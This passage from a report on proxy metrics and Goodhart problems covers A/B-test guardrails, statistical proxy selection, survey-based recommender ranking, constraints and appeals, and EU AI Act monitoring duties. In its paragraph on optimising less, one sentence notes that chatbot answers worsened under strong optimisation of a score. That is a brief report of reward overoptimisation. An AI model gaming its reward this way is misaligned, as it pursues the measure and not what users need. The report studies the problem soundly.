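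Suppose a search engine company uses such a rule to reject any change that lowers sessions per user by more than 0.5%. It would reject a change that lowers sessions per user by 2%, even if that change raised revenue by 30%.

Each measured change is an estimate, so the rule must also allow for chance. Suppose the standard deviation of sessions per user equals the average.

| Proposed change | Users in each group | Revenue | Sessions per user, with 95% interval | Decision |
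|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | +30% | −2.0% (−3.4% to −0.6%) | Refuse |
| B | 40,000 | +4% | 0.0% (−1.4% to +1.4%) | Test on more users |
| C | 640,000 | +4% | 0.0% (−0.35% to +0.35%) | Launch |

For change A, even the most favourable end of the interval is below the limit. Change B shows no fall, but the test was too small to rule out a loss of more than 0.5%. A company that treated "no significant fall" as permission to launch would approve B, and the smaller its tests, the more often it would approve harmful changes. By the formula in the previous section, reliably detecting a fall of 0.5% takes about 640,000 users in each group.

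Change A may be worth refusing even though it has raised revenue per session by about 33%, which means sessions would have to fall by roughly a quarter before the company earned less than at the start. The early 2% fall in sessions may be the beginning of a larger one, because in the experiment with deliberately worse search results, sessions per user rose for three days before falling. The Bing bug also produced a gain of about 30% by making search results bad. The company can still try to keep some of the extra revenue by redesigning the change, as Bing did when it showed fewer but longer advertisements.

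Small permitted losses add up. If a company launches twenty changes and each reduces sessions per user by 0.5%, the total loss is about 9.5%, even though each change was within the permitted limit. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) recommends a cumulative *holdback*, a comparison group that for a long time gets none of the changes launched based on the same proxy. This means some users go without real improvements for months.

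Guardrails can also raise false alarms. When Microsoft made links on the MSN homepage open in a new tab, the homepage's average loading time rose by 8.32%. Dmitriev and colleagues found that people no longer needed the back button, which had caused many quick reloads. With those reloads gone, slower first visits made up more of the average. Anyone who trusted the guardrail without investigating the increase might have rejected a harmless change.

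A guardrail protects only what it measures, so a service with several kinds of users needs several guardrails. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes an experiment to keep more job seekers active on the job-matching platform Wantedly Visit. The experiment also measured whether companies were leaving, in case job seekers had gained at their expense. A badly chosen guardrail can hinder a repair, as Zuckerberg's condition about MSI did.

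### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

Companies often call the long-run outcome they want to improve their *north star*. It may change too slowly to measure in a one- or two-week test, so they need a proxy that responds sooner. They can look through past experiments for measures that predicted later changes in the north star, rather than choosing a proxy by intuition.

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect in a new experiment and the true effect on the north star. This works out as

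quality = r / √(1 + noise / signal)

Here r is the correlation, across experiments, between the true effects on the proxy and on the north star. The signal is the variance of the true effects on the proxy across experiments. The noise is the variance that chance adds to the measured effect in the new experiment, and it is inversely proportional to the number of users.

The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the test. For example, clicks might respond readily to changes but have an r of only 0.4, while return visits might have an r of 0.8 but vary a lot by chance.

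| Proxy | r | Noise/signal, small test | Quality, small test | Quality, 20 times as many users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Return visits | 0.8 | 15 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Clicks are the better proxy in the small test, but return visits are better in the large one. The method can also combine several proxies, giving more weight to the less noisy ones when the test is small.

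Correlating the results of old experiments would overstate how good a proxy is. If chance puts more enthusiastic users in the treatment group, both clicks and return visits rise, even if the change did nothing. In one simulated example by Tripuraneni and colleagues, the correlation is 0.2 between the true effects and 0.7 between the chance errors. With the variances they chose, the correlation between the measured effects would be about 0.53. Their method estimates the chance errors separately and removes their influence.

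In 307 experiments from a large recommendation system, the combined proxy had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single measure and 0.28 for an earlier method of combining measures. Even 0.30 is low. Under the paper's assumptions, a proxy of that quality would move in the same direction as the north star only about 60% of the time. In practice, companies should make fewer mistakes than this suggests, because they usually act only on statistically significant effects.

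Zito and colleagues studied a related trade-off at Google. Across more than 300 experiments, measures that detected changes more often tended to agree less with the north star, the number of daily active users. The researchers looked for *Pareto optimal* combinations of measures, which cannot become more sensitive without agreeing less with the north star. They then tried their chosen proxy on over 500 later experiments.

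The proxy gave a significant result 8.5 times as often as the short-term north star metric. When the long-term effect was significant, the proxy detected it 72% of the time, against about 40% for the short-term north star. It never gave a significant result in the wrong direction in these experiments, and did so in fewer than 1% of experiments in other analyses. These later experiments are a better test than those used to build the proxy, but "long-term" meant only the last week of a 30-day experiment. Facebook's removal of quality measures looked good after a month and bad after two years, so a proxy fitted to the first month would have wrongly rated the removal as an improvement.

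Both methods also assume that future changes resemble past ones. Most experiments are small adjustments, so their results may be a poor guide to the effects of a radical redesign. Even with a good proxy, a company should still consider the north star when a test is large enough to measure it. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) derives a way to combine the two that gives the proxy more weight the better it has tracked the north star in past experiments.

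None of this shows a company whether its north star metric is worth pursuing. *Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) describes how Bing came closer to answering that question. Experts labelled past experiments as good or bad for users, and Bing then checked whether a proposed metric moved in the right direction on each. The experts looked at user studies and feedback as well as existing metrics, because labels based only on existing metrics would have favoured those metrics. They also couldn't rely on whether Bing had launched a change, since it launched some for other reasons.

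The share of successful queries counts a search only if it ends in a click and a long visit. But a person who asks for the time in Rome doesn't need to click if the answer appears at the top of the page. Showing the answer would help users but lower the metric, so an experiment that does this is a useful test of any replacement metric. Having experts label experiments is slow and expensive, and the experiments they find interesting are not typical, so Bing's analysts also tried new metrics on a random sample of experiments.

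### Surveys and other signals in ranking

Social platforms can ask people directly about the posts they see. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used such surveys in some form. Because a platform can survey people at random, the answers are less dominated by its most active users than clicks and comments are. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political content partly by its predictions of whether users would say a post was "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

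Survey answers depend on the wording of the question. People may respond differently to "Does this post make you angry?" and "Would this post make people angry?" On a five-point scale, most people choose 4 or 5. Companies can exploit the effects of wording. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

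Buttons such as "see less like this" are another source of information, but on most platforms only a few per cent of people use them. When Meta let people hide like counts, 0.72% turned the option on, whereas 35% left it on if that was the default. Even rare complaints can be useful. After Facebook used them to predict which posts people would dislike, inflammatory viral content fell by 8 to 10%. Groups of users sometimes coordinate their reports to suppress posts, so some platforms limit how much these signals count.

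Broader outcomes are much harder to change. Facebook's chief executive had linked the 2018 switch to MSI with people's well-being, but the company's survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and those kept on the old one for six months. Of the five rankings Stray and colleagues tested, only the one that added news and the one that moved toxic posts down had statistically significant effects on polarisation by themselves.

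In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using surveys in ranking made people more likely to return. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) now provides some. The company asked random viewers how well a video matched their interests, trained a model to predict their answers, and modestly boosted videos with high predicted ratings. Only 48.3% of the videos that its earlier rules identified as interesting to a viewer actually were. The new model raised this to 63.2%, so it was still wrong about more than a third of the videos it identified.

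In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention, without giving a figure. The results suggest that a company can ask people what interests them without losing engagement. But they are Meta's own figures, and the survey supplied both the training data and one of the measures of success. A video that matches someone's interests can still keep them up too late. Posts that broke Meta's rules fell by only 0.34%.

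*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports improvements in questionnaire answers, watch time and retention on another short-video platform. It claims "sustained user value", but its test lasted only seven days, which is too short to establish that. Six months later, *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) extended the same model with a correction for bias in satisfaction labels and reported further gains, again from a seven-day test. Its measures of satisfaction included watch time, likes and comments, which surveys were supposed to improve on.

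Companies can also write surveys around their own goals. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, describes a survey that asks people whether they intend to return to the platform. Their answers may predict retention better than clicks do, but someone can intend to return to a service they wish they used less.

### Constraints, limits and appeals

A *hard constraint* excludes certain policies however well they score. The meal firm could require the dispatcher to accept every order and keep every wait within an hour, which rules out both near-first and near-only. But minimising the average wait would still push the estate's wait up to the limit. If the firm can use any blend of the even-handed and near-first policies, the lowest permitted average is 26.4 minutes, with the estate waiting exactly 60. Any delay on the road would then take the estate's wait over an hour,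 so the firm should set the limit lower, perhaps at 50 minutes.

The firm also has to decide what happens on a stormy evening when no policy can meet the limit. If managers can simply switch the limit off, it will disappear when people need it most, as Meituan's limit on orders per rider did on stormy days. The firm has to identify each harm in advance too, because a limit on waiting times will not keep a courier from riding through red lights.

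Another option is to optimise less. A company can stop training early, cap scores or give a signal little weight. The best evidence comes from experiments with chatbots, in which answers improved under moderate optimisation but got worse under strong optimisation. But a limit can also block real improvements, and the company may not know where to set it. Limits also fail if harmful policies are easy to find. Near-first, for example, is only a small step from the even-handed policy, so even weak optimisation would produce it.

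People can also appeal a decision or ask someone to override it, which can bring out facts the system doesn't have, such as a patient's constant itching. But if the couriers are all busy, a manager who moves three complaining households to the front makes other people wait longer. People who don't know they have a bad score cannot appeal, and in the American hospital doctors' discretion did little to correct the ranking. Appeals are more useful if somebody counts them and looks for a pattern, because a hundred similar complaints are a reason to examine the objective, even if staff have settled each one fairly.

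### Every new objective is also a proxy

All these repairs still depend on measurements, so a sceptic may say they only exchange one Goodhart problem for another. The meal firm's new objective has this weakness. If it counts only whether a meal arrives within the hour, a delivery that takes 61 minutes scores the same as one that takes three hours. Once an order is late, delivering it sooner doesn't improve the score, so the program may leave it until last.

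The change is still useful, because on an ordinary evening the new objective selects the policy that serves everyone, which the old one never did. A new objective is an improvement if the policies that score best on it serve the purpose better than those the company would otherwise use. A higher correlation with the purpose in old data does not establish this, because the new system will behave differently. The company needs to run the new dispatcher and check an outcome the dispatcher was not built to improve, perhaps by phoning a random sample of customers.

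The company must then keep that outcome separate from the measures its systems optimise. Zito and colleagues found several measures that tracked the north star and added them to Google's machine-learning systems. They say this led to launches that improved people's long-term experience. That may be a good use of the measures, but once a system optimises a measure, it can raise it without improving the service, so the company needs a new check.

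Periodic review is better than a one-off repair if the new proxy will eventually stop working. The theorem on updating a proxy supports periodic review, but only if the system changes little between reviews. Every five to six months, Google refits the proxy that Zito and colleagues describe. Refitting can correct outdated weights, but it doesn't change the north star, the number of daily active users. If that is a bad goal, refitting only helps the company pursue it more accurately. A full review therefore also includes checking whether the goal is still right and whom it leaves out.

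### Who may change a profitable objective

An engineer can usually roll back a crashing program without reconsidering the company's goals, because everyone wants the service to run. Changing an objective may reduce revenue or make some customers wait longer so that others wait less, and the people who discover the problem often lack the authority to make that choice. Amazon's safety researchers could recommend ending warnings for slow work, but the company's leaders decided whether to do it.

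Bonuses and team goals make it harder to change the objective. A product manager at Facebook who approved a correction to MSI might miss a target. Giving the decision to someone whose pay does not depend on the metric would remove that conflict, but the company would still have a financial interest in the outcome. Google had a financial reason to change its advertising auction, but a company has no such incentive when the harm falls on people who are not customers, such as pedestrians, and regulators may have to supply one.

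### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. These include safety components of regulated products such as lifts, and systems for sensitive uses such as employment, education and access to essential services. Software that ranks warehouse workers by speed would probably count under employment. Video recommendation is not listed as a high-risk use, but another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to assess risks from their recommender systems.

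Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after it goes on sale, to check that it still complies with the Act. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them. A serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

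The word "or" suggests that no malfunction is required. A high-risk system that works as specified would then be covered if, for example, its label caused unlawful discrimination. But many of the harms in this report are too mild or too gradual to qualify. A provider may also fail to report an incident because it never connects one worker's sore back with a target for items per hour.

Monitoring under Article 72 could reveal some of these problems. It checks whether a system complies with the Act rather than whether it achieves its purpose, but the Act also requires providers to consider foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. Under Article 82, authorities can demand action on a high-risk system that presents a risk even if it complies with the Act.

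A 2026 amendment may exclude some systems with wrong objectives from the category of safety components. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), software intended solely for purposes such as "performance optimisation" or "service efficiency" has no safety function. However, a system still counts as a safety component if its "failure or malfunctioning" would endanger health and safety, according to the official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

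Suppose a lift's software minimises average waiting time by closing the doors too quickly for frail passengers. The software meets its requirements, so nothing has failed under Leveson's definition. But people did not get what they needed, so the service has failed under the definition of Avizienis and colleagues. A court that followed Leveson's definition might find that the exception did not apply. The choice of definition mattered little for the Mars lander, but it could decide whether the lift's software is high-risk.

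The Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, also delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively. The legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and on national authorities that were not ready.

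The start date for monitoring and incident reporting is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* says that Articles 72 and 73 have applied to systems in regulated products since 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026* confirms that the Act's general application date did not move, except for provisions with their own dates. But an early start may have little practical effect until 2028, because a duty to check compliance means little before the requirements themselves apply.

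The Commission's guidance is also unfinished. It published a draft on incident reporting on 26 September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, and FPF lists guidance on post-market monitoring among the documents the Commission must publish. The Omnibus makes the Commission's AI Office the only supervisor under the Act for AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This does not by itself make an ordinary video recommender high-risk.
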